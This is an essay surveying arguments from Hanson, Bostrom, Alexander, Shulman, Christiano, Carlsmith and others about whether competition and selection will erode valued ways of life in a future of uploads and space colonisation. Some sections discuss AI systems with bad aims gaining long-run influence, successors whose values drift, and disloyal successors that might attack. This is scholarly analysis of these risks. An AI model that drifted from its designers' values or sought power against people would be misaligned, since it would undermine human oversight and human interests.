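Given known physics, income per head almost certainly cannot keep doubling for a million years. The claim that income will fall back to subsistence is less certain, because it assumes that people will remain free to have as many descendants as they like. One reader of Hanson's essay called this assumption unreasonable, arguing that those in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. Hanson had allowed for strong central control as an exception, so he and the reader disagree mainly about how likely such control is. Fifteen years later,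 in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson admitted that he had hardly considered how hard and painful it might be to get from the present back to well-adapted behaviour.

### Why a free market might not protect valued ways of life

Bostrom describes two ways in which *eudaemonic* agents, his term for those who keep their consciousness and their hobbies, could lose the competition. They might gradually lose their resources until they died out. They might also survive indefinitely, in undiminished numbers, while others grew so much faster that the eudaemonic share of the world's wealth fell towards zero. He would count the second outcome as a disaster too, because the others would have used up space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

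How bad it would be for eudaemonic agents' share of resources to dwindle depends on what one values. It would matter little to someone who mainly wants music and friendship to exist somewhere in the universe, but it could be nearly as bad as extinction for someone who wants as much of them as possible. A smaller share can also amount to more resources. Eudaemonic agents would have 50 units if they held half of 100, but 100 units if they held a tenth of 1,000. Bostrom accepts this and says that agents without feelings, such as robots that own property, could do more good than harm if they increased total resources enough.

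That suggests leaving the matter to a market. People who value a eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves, and governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more. An upload could own a fleet of mindless machines and spend the profits on concerts. Bostrom has three doubts about this.

Eudaemonic agents, which value more than growth, may not be able to keep what they own. Agents that care only about growth might seize their property or lobby for laws that transfer it. Theft could go in either direction, but Bostrom expects eudaemonic agents to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive. He doesn't think even open war would necessarily eliminate them, since the opposing sides would probably not divide neatly between the two kinds of agent. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents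 could join the winning side early and have their safety guaranteed afterwards.

Owners may also change their minds. Error-correcting codes can make an upload's copy exact, but the copy will still learn, add new abilities and be influenced by others. Bostrom suggests that before altering itself, an upload could appoint a copy with the authority to undo the change. If some eudaemonic agents come to care only about growth, at least as many must change the other way to make up for it. Heirs can lose interest in growth too, but agents who convert to growth multiply faster than those who turn to pursuits such as gardening.

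The last doubt is about free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay 100 dollars to make sure that eudaemonic life still exists in the distant future, and that a conservation fund could achieve this for 10 million dollars, or 10 dollars each. Each person can see that her own 10 dollars won't decide whether the fund succeeds, so they all spend the money on something else. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*, one that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Free riding does not always prevent people from supplying one. A single billionaire who cared enough could pay for the whole fund, though she would have to keep her wealth and her values for as long as the fund needed them.

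### Races for unclaimed space

Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover what nobody owns yet, which is nearly the whole universe. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what would happen if it went to whoever arrived first. Colonists send out small ships, or "seeds", that settle at "oases" such as stars, grow there and then launch seeds of their own. Hanson assumes that colonists want different things and act independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, which seems especially hard when the claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. After long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be descended from those who did whatever it took to move fastest, regardless of what the first colonists wanted.

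In a slightly simplified form, the strategy that wins at the frontier solves this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from one oasis to the next, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 10 arrive. Another colony could launch earlier, with only 100 seeds, and one would still arrive, so that colony would replace itself and pull ahead. Other colonies can shorten their stays in the same way, until on average exactly one seed from each oasis survives. By then the frontier colonists have no slack, because everything they grow goes into making up for losses on the way.

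Frontier colonies would also pay far more for tougher ships. If ships face a constant risk of destruction per light year, halving that risk raises a one-in-a-million chance of arriving to one in a thousand, so the tougher ship would be worth up to a thousand times the cost of a plain one. A colony that spent part of its income on concert halls would soon fall behind those that spent it on ships.

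Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns through the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light take too long to interest a colonist in a hurry, so the racers would leave a great deal behind. Slower settlers with quite different values might later use it. A second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson says that neglecting such slower waves may be the most serious omission in his analysis. He predicts that any stragglers descended from the racers would be impatient to catch up and would build nothing lasting, but this does not apply to settlers who never joined the race. So the model gives strong reason to think that selection would control the frontier, but it is much less clear whether selection would eventually control most of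 the universe.

### Moloch and value erosion

Bostrom's and Hanson's most dramatic cases depend on exotic technology, but the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander finds his in ordinary life. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes situations in which competition leads everyone to an outcome that nobody likes. Zvi counts fourteen of these in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, including people who greatly overpay for a dollar at auction, rats whose population grows until the only survivors are those that do nothing but compete and eat, and fishermen who can't agree to use filters. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's notes on Alexander's essay, adds arms races, corruption and the pursuit of degrees for show.

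Suppose a hundred fish farms share a lake, and each would earn 1,000 dollars a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm 10 dollars a month, so if nobody filters, they all earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns 700 dollars. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns 990 dollars, while the others earn 690. If the others follow him one by one, they all end up earning nothing again.

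Alexander describes a general pattern in which people compete to achieve X and somebody finds a way to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X." Those who do it prosper, those who refuse fall behind, and eventually everyone has done it. Their relative positions are then much as before, but the value is gone, and they start looking for another value to sacrifice. He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch is the answer to the question of who keeps a system going that everybody hates. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, reprints a passage explaining that nobody believes in the demon, and that the name was chosen because imagining the system as an agent makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

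The essay describes how competition can make people sacrifice one thing they value after another, and observes that this requires neither unusual minds nor malicious people. It is weaker as a forecast, because its fourteen examples show that people can get caught in such traps, but not how often they escape. For example, scientists have rewarded doubtful statistics, but other scientists then organised replications and raised the standards. Many governments are corrupt, but few take most of what their citizens own.

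*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the picture changes a great deal if people are only 95% selfish instead of wholly selfish. Suppose that this means a fish farmer gives his neighbours' losses one-twentieth of the weight of his own. By switching off his filter he saves 300 dollars, loses 10 himself and costs the other 99 farmers 990 in total, which he counts as about 50. He still switches it off. If the filter cost 50 dollars a month, he would leave it on. A little kindness can therefore solve the problem when the sacrifice is small. The kind farmer still earns less than a neighbour who doesn't care, however, and if the neighbour uses the difference to buy more of the lake, the proportion of kind farmers will fall. (Competition that leaves everyone worse off than an available agreement would is a different problem from a lasting disadvantage that one side suffers because of its values,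 although the fishermen can have both.)

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts with developers in a close technology race, who have an incentive to cut corners on safety because it slows them down. In a model of advanced AI that UChicago Harris describes, each firm likewise spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter the race. Dafoe points out that the same reasoning extends beyond safety, since decision-makers have a reason to sacrifice any human value that conflicts with competitive performance. As possible contemporary examples, he mentions the erosion of privacy, of relative equality and of markets without monopolies.

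He calls the lasting loss *value erosion* and describes it as the spread of "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) which lock-in bad values", a phrase quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Value erosion*. He adds *lock-in* to Alexander's picture, meaning a state in which some values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. A polluted lake can recover once the farmers reach an agreement, but if the winners of a competition fix their own values in place, nobody may be left who wants to reverse the loss. Dafoe says that this *could* happen, so like Bostrom he is describing a risk and not making a forecast. He is firmer about the underlying pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says that once one group has adopted an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

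### How well the premises hold up

The premise that new variants will arise is the easiest to accept. Bostrom argues that they probably exist already, since some people today would happily give up their leisure to make thousands of copies of themselves if they could. A society could prevent new variants only by banning nearly all experiment and self-improvement, and he considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

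It is harder to establish that what people value puts competitors at a disadvantage, and this has to be argued one value at a time. A company that cares only about profit will neglect its workers' welfare if welfare reduces profit, but it will send them home on time if rested workers make fewer mistakes. Carmakers advertise safety because buyers pay for it. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Ronn's summary of his book on the subject, therefore overstates the conflict when it argues that in a world of limited resources, anyone who optimises for one thing while remaining indifferent to another will by default work against the other. Some valued traits might last because they are useful, and a summary of Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* mentions intelligence, consciousness and cooperation as candidates. But in a contest that lasts for thousands of generations,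 a disadvantage of a fraction of a percent is enough to remove a trait.

It is uncertain whether selection will have thousands of generations under steady conditions. As Assadi pointed out, new technology can change what wins before selection has finished. A population of copied minds that doubles every week would go through about fifty doublings in a year, but if those minds also speed up invention, what wins may change just as quickly, leaving selection no further ahead. Hanson argues that an em economy would grow mainly by adding ems and less by innovation, so its world would seem more stable to them than ours does to us. This is one of the less secure parts of his forecast. Bostrom adds that losses need not wait for generations of selection, since a society that anticipates competition may cut back on its festivals and poets before any rival has overtaken it.

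The remaining premise is that nobody will restrain the competition, which Bostrom doesn't assert. He thinks that a singleton could restrain it, but that a power ruling only part of the world would fall behind if it tried. Hanson argues that partial restraint can even backfire, since a poorly enforced limit on reproduction favours whoever is best at getting around it. But he doesn't treat the outcome as settled either. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that what future colonists will be like depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict so much from physical limits and selection only because animals coordinate so little beyond their own group, so a forecast that treats our descendants the same way assumes that they will coordinate no better.

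## The case that capable agents can compete and keep their values

An agent that plans to stop growing one day can grow as fast as an agent that doesn't. For example, people who love concerts need not lose a race for the stars to people who care only about ships, because the concert lovers could build ships now and concert halls later. If they match their rivals until the race is over, they will own about as much as their rivals do and can then spend all of it on music.

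People already compete while keeping their values on a small scale. A woman who wants to be a sculptor may take a well-paid job in insurance, save for twenty years and then buy a studio. During those years, an observer at the office could not tell her from a colleague who simply likes insurance. She may also come to like insurance, or never feel that she has saved enough to leave. Both problems also arise for civilisations.

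### Shulman's two civilisations

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to Hanson's race for unclaimed space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations beginning to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives. The Locusts have power-maximising values and want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within range and wait until they arrived to start creating happy lives.

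Goals would add very little to a spaceship's load. Shulman expected colonists to send probes that land, build copies of themselves and launch them. Each probe would need an AI system, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to the data, or the probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders. Since data would make up only a small part of a probe's mass, the extra data might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as meteorite strikes would make much more difference.

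These numbers are guesses, and they leave less room for error than they seem to. If the civilisations start ten light years apart, the Eudaimonians are at most ten light years closer to the galaxies on their own side. A penalty of one part in a billion would use up that head start over 10 billion light years. Shulman's estimate is a thousand times smaller. That margin is comfortable if the goal is a few lines of code, but perhaps not if it affects how the colonists build their probes.

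The Locusts' faster growth has only a limited time to take effect, because the universe is expanding. Expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and the more distant ones recede faster, so probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light years. If there were endless unclaimed galaxies in every direction, even the smallest penalty on the Eudaimonians' growth would eventually let the Locusts surround them and take nearly everything.

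Hanson's racers also destroyed much of what they passed, for example by taking whole solar systems apart for fuel. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, because early gains in speed would win them more than they burned. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. He pointed out that an even split with no waste could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

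Hanson, commenting on Shulman's essay, agreed that a group could keep a large share of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay for probes that benefit only strangers, when plain replicators would be simpler to build. The reply was that sending the first probes would require a huge common effort, and few people would rally around a plan to send out Locusts.

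### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected altruistic values to have more influence in the future than they have now. He was arguing against the view that evolution will eventually strip away empathy. He argued that if one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, the first will also gather resources before she starts making people happy, or join with others to stop him.

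Evolution on Earth doesn't seem to have worked like this, and Christiano offered two reasons. First, animals don't choose what to do by working backwards from a distant goal. A rabbit eats and mates because it has urges to, so rabbits could only evolve to multiply by evolving urges that lead them to do so. Companies are a little like this. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. Second, humans pass on their values badly. A foundation can only grow by hiring, and its new staff slowly pull its values back towards those of the people available to hire. Christiano thought that machines might avoid both limits.

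If they did, he argued, selection would act on patience. The mathematics of saving shows why. Take an investor with *log utility*, meaning that a 1% rise in her spending adds the same satisfaction whether she is rich or poor. She earns a return r on her wealth, and she discounts the future at a rate δ, so that satisfaction a year from now counts for δ less than satisfaction today. If she puts off spending a dollar, it grows at r, but she cares about the result less at the rate δ. She therefore does best if her spending rises by r − δ a year. She can achieve this by spending a share δ of her wealth every year and reinvesting the rest, which gives

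growth of wealth = r − δ

If investments return 5% a year, an investor with a discount rate of 1% gets richer by 4% a year, and one with a discount rate of 3% gets richer by 2% a year. If they start with equal wealth, after a century the patient investor has e^((0.04 − 0.02) × 100) = e², or about 7.4 times as much as the other.

The formula does not depend on what either investor buys, whether hospitals or yachts. If an investor plans to give everything to hospitals in a hundred years and spends nothing until then, her wealth grows at the full 5%, the same rate as that of a miser who values wealth for its own sake. Selection works against spending now, so it works against good values only to the extent that they require it.

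Christiano gave two examples from outside finance. People who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, and people who care what the government will be like in a hundred years will use their influence to shape that rather than to win today's disputes. He concluded that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care what happens then.

He also had to explain why such people's values would be good. He observed that people tend to reason in more socially praiseworthy ways about the far future than about their own affairs, and that few of them want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He expected a world run on humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse, by his own values, than one run on his preferences, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was generalising mostly from academics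 and intellectuals. This is the weaker half of the argument, since founders of dynasties and religious sects care about the distant future too. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's post, concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

Patient families have the same weakness as expanding dynasties, since the heirs may not share the founder's patience. If they don't, the family keeps the founder's lead over its neighbours but stops extending it.

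### How a long view limits choice

Hanson makes a similar prediction in *Long Views Are Coming*. Predators plan for only part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead to have grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and today's organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. He expects competition to keep selecting for agents that plan further ahead, until those that care about the distant future and can plan for it dominate. One obstacle is that long-term planners have poor incentives. A failed five-year plan may end a planner's career, but someone who makes a fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career before it fails. Hanson suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to hold long-term planners to account.

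He welcomes this change, but in *Long Views Are Competitive* he concludes that the further ahead agents look, the more competition determines what they do now. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours has no need to work or eat, and can betray her friends without consequence. A person who cares about the next decade must keep her job and her friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will almost certainly last a year, but is less likely to last for decades. Christiano's patient altruist has almost no freedom to act differently while the competition lasts, because she has decided to behave like her most ruthless competitor.

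Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view ignore this and assume that somebody can control the competition. A reader replied that this assumption may be a reasonable basis for planning. If strong competition leads to the same result whatever anyone does today, people can change the outcome only in worlds where competition is weak, so those are the worlds worth planning for.

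The process might not end with patience either. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He thinks this simple, explicit aim would probably do better in varied environments than the mess of habits and desires that led humans to have descendants in the past. But Christiano's altruist could adopt the same aim as a means to something else, and selection would not disfavour her while she acted on it. Hanson's prediction therefore needs a reason why agents that want descendants for their own sake would do better than agents that want them as a means to something else. In a note added to the same post, he allows that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some equilibria, though he thinks such equilibria would be hard to maintain.

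### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) applies the idea to a world with powerful AI systems. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence that people can use for whatever they turn out to want.

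The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, ignore it, and follow that same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players have the same moves available. Competition for the future is similar only if any agent can do what another can with the same amount of resources. If so, people who start with 60% of the world's resources should be able to keep about 60% of the influence over what happens.

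Christiano meant this as an assumption for other arguments and did not claim to have established it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the post with him, pointed out that humans can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Most people also care less about the distant future than an AI system might, which would give the AI at least a one-time advantage. Christiano thought the basic dynamics would stay the same after that. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer, if on reflection they would have wanted to care more about the long term.

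Wei Dai also worried that an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the user wouldn't have to choose the strategy. She could ask her AI system to make money and make sure that she stayed in control of it, instead of telling it to start a car company because she had heard they were profitable. But he worried that people would hand their resources to badly designed systems that seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than dropping out of the competition, because they would be strengthening their rivals.

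### What an agreement can and cannot cure

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people often treat as one. Different parties can do the work, direct it with their values, and benefit from it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will almost certainly be unable to compete as workers once technology is advanced enough, but AI systems could still compete for them. So human values may remain competitive even if human labour doesn't. He then asked what could still go wrong if AI systems faithfully pursued whatever values people gave them.

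Competition may be *negative-sum*, leaving all participants worse off than an available agreement would. Suppose two countries each spend 30% of their income on weapons, when both would be equally safe if each spent 5%. Both would like to sign a treaty, but they have difficulty trusting each other to keep it. Strategy stealing offers no protection here, because copying a rival preserves an agent's share but may not preserve the total. If two civilisations copy each other's every move and their race uses up nine-tenths of the galaxies, each ends up with half of what is left, or a twentieth of the original total.

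Some values may instead be at an inherent disadvantage. An AI system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would agree not to burn galaxies, because it needs the metal. An agent that wants only to burn resources and move on has nothing to gain from that agreement. Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will help people make credible agreements and so avoid much negative-sum competition, but he doesn't think agreements can remove an inherent disadvantage. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish clearly enough between the two problems. The fish farmers with their filters have a negative-sum problem, which an agreement would solve. But if one farmer wanted the lake to be dirty, the others would have to stop him, buy him out or put up with him.

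Some power-maximizing agents would be easier to deal with than others. An agent that wants as many descendants as possible has a reason to sign a treaty, because it also loses when a race burns matter its descendants could have lived on. Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that wants to burn the matter as an end in itself.

### Where copying the winner fails

Carlsmith lists several reasons an agent with good values might be unable to copy a rival, and he worries most about rivals that maximize power. Suppose that burning one galaxy lets a civilisation claim an extra half a galaxy. A civilisation that wants galaxies to live in loses by doing this, however patient it is, but one that only wants to be ahead will do it every time. Shulman's Eudaimonians can match the Locusts as long as expanding faster gains more resources than it uses up. Beyond that point, they can keep up only by destroying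 galaxies they wanted to live in.

Moral constraints have a similar effect. If a rival's plan depends on lying or breaking treaties, an agent that refuses to do either can't copy it. Honesty may also bring advantages, because others are more willing to deal with an agent that keeps its word, but a rival can be honest except when dishonesty would benefit it more.

Sometimes it would be wrong for an agent to copy the winning strategy even if it could. If the most productive economy ran on suffering or tyranny, an altruist who adopted it for a thousand years would cause a thousand years of harm before she did any good, and the good might never make up for it. Some people take comfort from the success of liberal economies and democracies. Carlsmith replies that about a hundred years of history is a small sample for judging which of all possible political systems would win.

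Good agents may also have dependants to protect. Biological humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI system that cares about them must use resources to provide and protect all of this. A rival with nobody to look after can put the same resources into weapons, and can gain a further advantage by threatening the humans.

Persuasion could also work against good values if other values are easier to spread. An agent can match a rival's advertising budget, but copying the rival's message would mean giving up the values it was competing for.

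Finally, agents who don't stop to think may get ahead of those who do, even if they would regret it on reflection. In Shulman's setting, stopping to reflect could leave an agent very far behind. If two civilisations start ten light years apart and one spends a century deciding what it wants before launching any probes, the other's probes, travelling at close to the speed of light, will have passed it in every direction by then.

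Carlsmith concedes that this list is a little unfair to strategy stealing, because he can pick a rival with any possible values, and some values are bound to give an advantage. Real rivals may have scruples and dependants of their own, and the most dangerous kind might never arise. There is also no single ranking of competitors, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. But he suspects a steady pressure toward valuing money or growth for its own sake. Each shift that way may give an agent a small advantage, so selection could slowly produce the rivals that strategy stealing can't handle.

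### Successors that may not stay loyal

The sculptor's plan can also fail if her values change. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues for this reason that there is at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. The strategy-stealing argument depends on an agent being able to ensure, without using any resources, that its future self and its successors share its values. But an agent that is happy for its successors to have power, whatever they value, does not need to use resources on this.

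Two groups of AI systems might redesign themselves every year, with one testing each new version to make sure it still wants concerts and the other releasing whatever is most capable. The careless group can move sooner and try stranger designs, and the careful group can match its speed only by dropping the tests. Humans face the same trade-off in milder forms. Some people give to charity while they are young because they are afraid they will stop wanting to, although they might have had more to give later. Some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Many countries founded colonies that later broke away, but some of those colonies became so powerful that they spread their parent countries' influence much further than obedient ones might have.

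There is a limit to how careless an agent can be about its successors, because if they don't resemble it at all, it has not really left any. The contributor therefore expects selection to favour some intermediate degree of loyalty, and speculates that loyalty will be lower near new frontiers, where moving first brings large gains, and higher where all the resources already have owners.

The effect on a careful group is easy to calculate. Let c be the growth that the group gives up each year by checking its successors, and m the share of its members that drift away each year in spite of the checks. If the groups start equal and are otherwise alike, then after t years

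careful group / careless group = e^(−(c + m)t)

If c and m add up to 0.1% a year, the careful group is 37% as large as the careless one after a thousand years, and less than 0.005% as large after ten thousand. If the careful group instead gives up a tenth of its resources only once, it stays 90% as large forever. A lasting solution that takes a moderate share of the group's resources once is therefore much better than one that takes a little every year.

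There are three common arguments that staying loyal to their values will put machines at very little disadvantage. The first is that an AI system might keep its goals in one component and its knowledge and planning in others, so it could upgrade the others without changing its goals. The contributor answers that current AI systems aren't divided this neatly, and that a component labelled "goals" might not control what the system does.

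Others appeal to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, a highly capable agent that loves concerts is possible. But such an agent may still be less likely to come into existence than others, and may need more resources to design its successors.

People also point out that humans die and cannot read one another's minds, while a computer can copy an AI system exactly and other systems can inspect it. Shulman relied on exact copying for his probes, but, as with Bostrom's uploads, copying doesn't stop a mind from changing later. It also does little to help an agent that must replace itself with something better to keep up. The contributor adds that authoritarian societies try hardest to preserve their values and are not the most powerful today. A reader called this analogy contrived because people are born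 with wants that such societies frustrate, and many leave when they can. The objection seems fair, since an AI system's designer might be able to choose its wants.

The same reader had a better argument about the effort needed to preserve goals. A civilisation that can take stars apart could put ten times the necessary resources into checking a successor and hardly notice, while a disloyal successor might attack it. The first AI system that wanted to preserve its goals might have to work out how from scratch, but later upgrades would then take almost no extra effort, so the formula would count that effort only once. The contributor replied that checking may get harder as minds become more intelligent. A superintelligent system could almost certainly check a human-sized mind in five minutes, but it may find a successor more intelligent than itself as hard to check as we would find one more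 intelligent than us.

Even if keeping their values eventually puts agents at almost no competitive disadvantage, selection could act for a long time before then and shape the values that later become permanent. When a reader raised a similar point in 2013, Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle it well at more than 50%, but not as high as 90%.

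Even if competition keeps shaping values, people today could still influence the result. Agents mostly have to adapt to other agents, so there may be many stable outcomes, and a civilisation's starting point may affect which one it reaches. Animals still carry traits that their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since, though nobody could have predicted which traits would last.

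### Whether it is ever safe to stop

An agent that always finds a reason to delay building the things it values, such as concert halls, will never build them. It will fill the universe with the same things as a power-maximizer, so the difference in their values won't matter.

It is dangerous for a civilisation to stop putting all its wealth into growth before its rivals do. If it spends even 1% of its wealth a year on music, it grows one percentage point more slowly than an equal that spends nothing, and it may end up too small to defend itself. If both love music, they can agree to start spending on it at the same time, but if one has power-maximizing values, the other has to wait for something else to end the competition.

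In Shulman's version, the race ends when no unclaimed galaxies are left within reach, but owners must still defend what they hold. One of Shulman's readers feared that they would have to put everything into attack and defence. Whether they would depends largely on how much easier it is to defend a star system than to take it. The reply was that an owner expecting an attack could still use its resources quickly, running happy lives at once instead of waiting trillions of years. There would be fewer of these lives, because computers can do more with the same energy when the universe is colder.

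The longer the wait, the more loyal successors have to be. If checking and drift together shrink a careful group by 0.1% a year relative to a careless one, the careful group will still be about 61% as large after waiting 500 years. Over 10 billion years, a relative loss of only one part in a billion a year would leave it less than 0.005% as large. Error-correcting codes could probably keep stored instructions intact for that long. A civilisation that keeps inventing new kinds of minds would find it much harder to preserve its values that reliably, and one that stops inventing them may lose to a rival that doesn't.

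## The case that competition can be stopped or limited by choice

A civilisation that puts off building its concert halls until competition ends needs something to end the competition. Assadi thinks three conditions could do so: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

### World government

A legislature that raises farm wages has to keep out grain from countries that don't, but a world government would have no foreign competitors. Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force within a territory, by extending the territory to everywhere that humans or their successors live. Such a government could forbid a practice everywhere at once and punish anyone who tried to profit from it. It might also fail to act, or act badly, so a world government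 would make a chosen future possible but wouldn't guarantee one.

Bostrom considers two ways of using this power against the futures he fears, in which minds lose consciousness or do nothing but work. The first is to prevent agents that care only about growth from arising. Encrypted control systems could stop random copying errors, but not changes that come from learning. Some people alive today also already care only about growth, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

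Bostrom's main remedy is to change which types are fit. Laws and customs already help determine this, so a society could adjust them to favour minds that keep their hobbies. He prefers taxes to bans because renting mental abilities from specialists would often be efficient, and a tax would let the practice continue where it brings the greatest returns.

Suppose that minds which rent everything increase their wealth by 5% a year and hobbyists by 4%. A government taxes the renters' wealth at a rate τ and gives the money to the hobbyists, who hold a share s of all wealth. Both groups grow equally fast when

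5% − τ = 4% + τ(1 − s) / s, which gives τ = s × 1%

If the hobbyists hold a tenth of the wealth, a tax of 0.1% a year is enough to keep their share steady, and everyone's wealth grows at 4.9%. If they hold half, the tax needed is 0.5%, and everyone's wealth grows at 4.5%.

Those taxes are low, but Bostrom argues that only a singleton could sustain them. An untaxed neighbouring power made up entirely of renters grows at 5%. After a thousand years, its wealth relative to the taxing power's has risen by a factor of about 2.6 if hobbyists hold a tenth of the taxing power's wealth, and by a factor of about 118 if they hold half. The tax stops selection among the minds inside one power, but selection resumes between the two powers. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can keep the tax forever.

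Bostrom uses "singleton" loosely enough to cover a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most people's lives alone. It could also permit experiments, as long as it could still step in if one went wrong. It could coexist with agents that care only about growth, as humans do with thousands of species that share none of their interests, and would need to restrain only the agents that threatened to take over the hobbyists' niche.

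It is hard to say whether any such power will exist. Over the history of life, the largest units of organisation have grown, from single cells to sponges to ant colonies and wolf packs. Human societies have gone from small bands to a world economy with a few superpowers. Bostrom thinks the logical end of this trend is a singleton, though none has existed so far. Assadi adds that a world government would have to last. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, a government that broke up after one million years would have ruled for 0.2% of that time.

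A world government could form more or less voluntarily. Very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a single world elite that could slowly turn into a kind of government. But today's international bodies mostly can't force countries to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds that they are trying to build weapons, a fairly weak threat. The push toward world government might also come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in the year 600 trying to predict who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

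The other route is conquest, which a large gap in growth could make possible. Britain industrialised first and went from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. But the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a rise of about 108-fold. AI systems that improve themselves might produce a gap that large, although several countries might accelerate at almost the same time.

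Even 95% might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. But if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without being any richer than its rivals.

### Agreements among many powers

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that nobody spoiled a neighbour's catch. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases, and Assadi uses them to show that people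 can solve such problems without a government over them. He also cites the global campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases are weaker evidence about the agreements he has in mind, because a country that gave up a decisive weapon while others cheated might lose everything, whereas a fisher in that position would have lost some fish.

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them both. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if each has secret weapons, the first may put its chance of winning at 80% while the second puts its chance at 60%.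 The first then demands at least 70 and the second at least 50, which adds up to more than the 100 they have to divide.

Rival countries could avoid a war by comparing weapons, but a country that proves its missiles would survive a surprise attack may reveal how to destroy them. Cryptographers can already use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that rivals could one day use such methods to release only the facts their bargain depends on. Reliable lie detectors might similarly show how determined a leader is to fight. But technology may also make deception easier, and he thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be larger.

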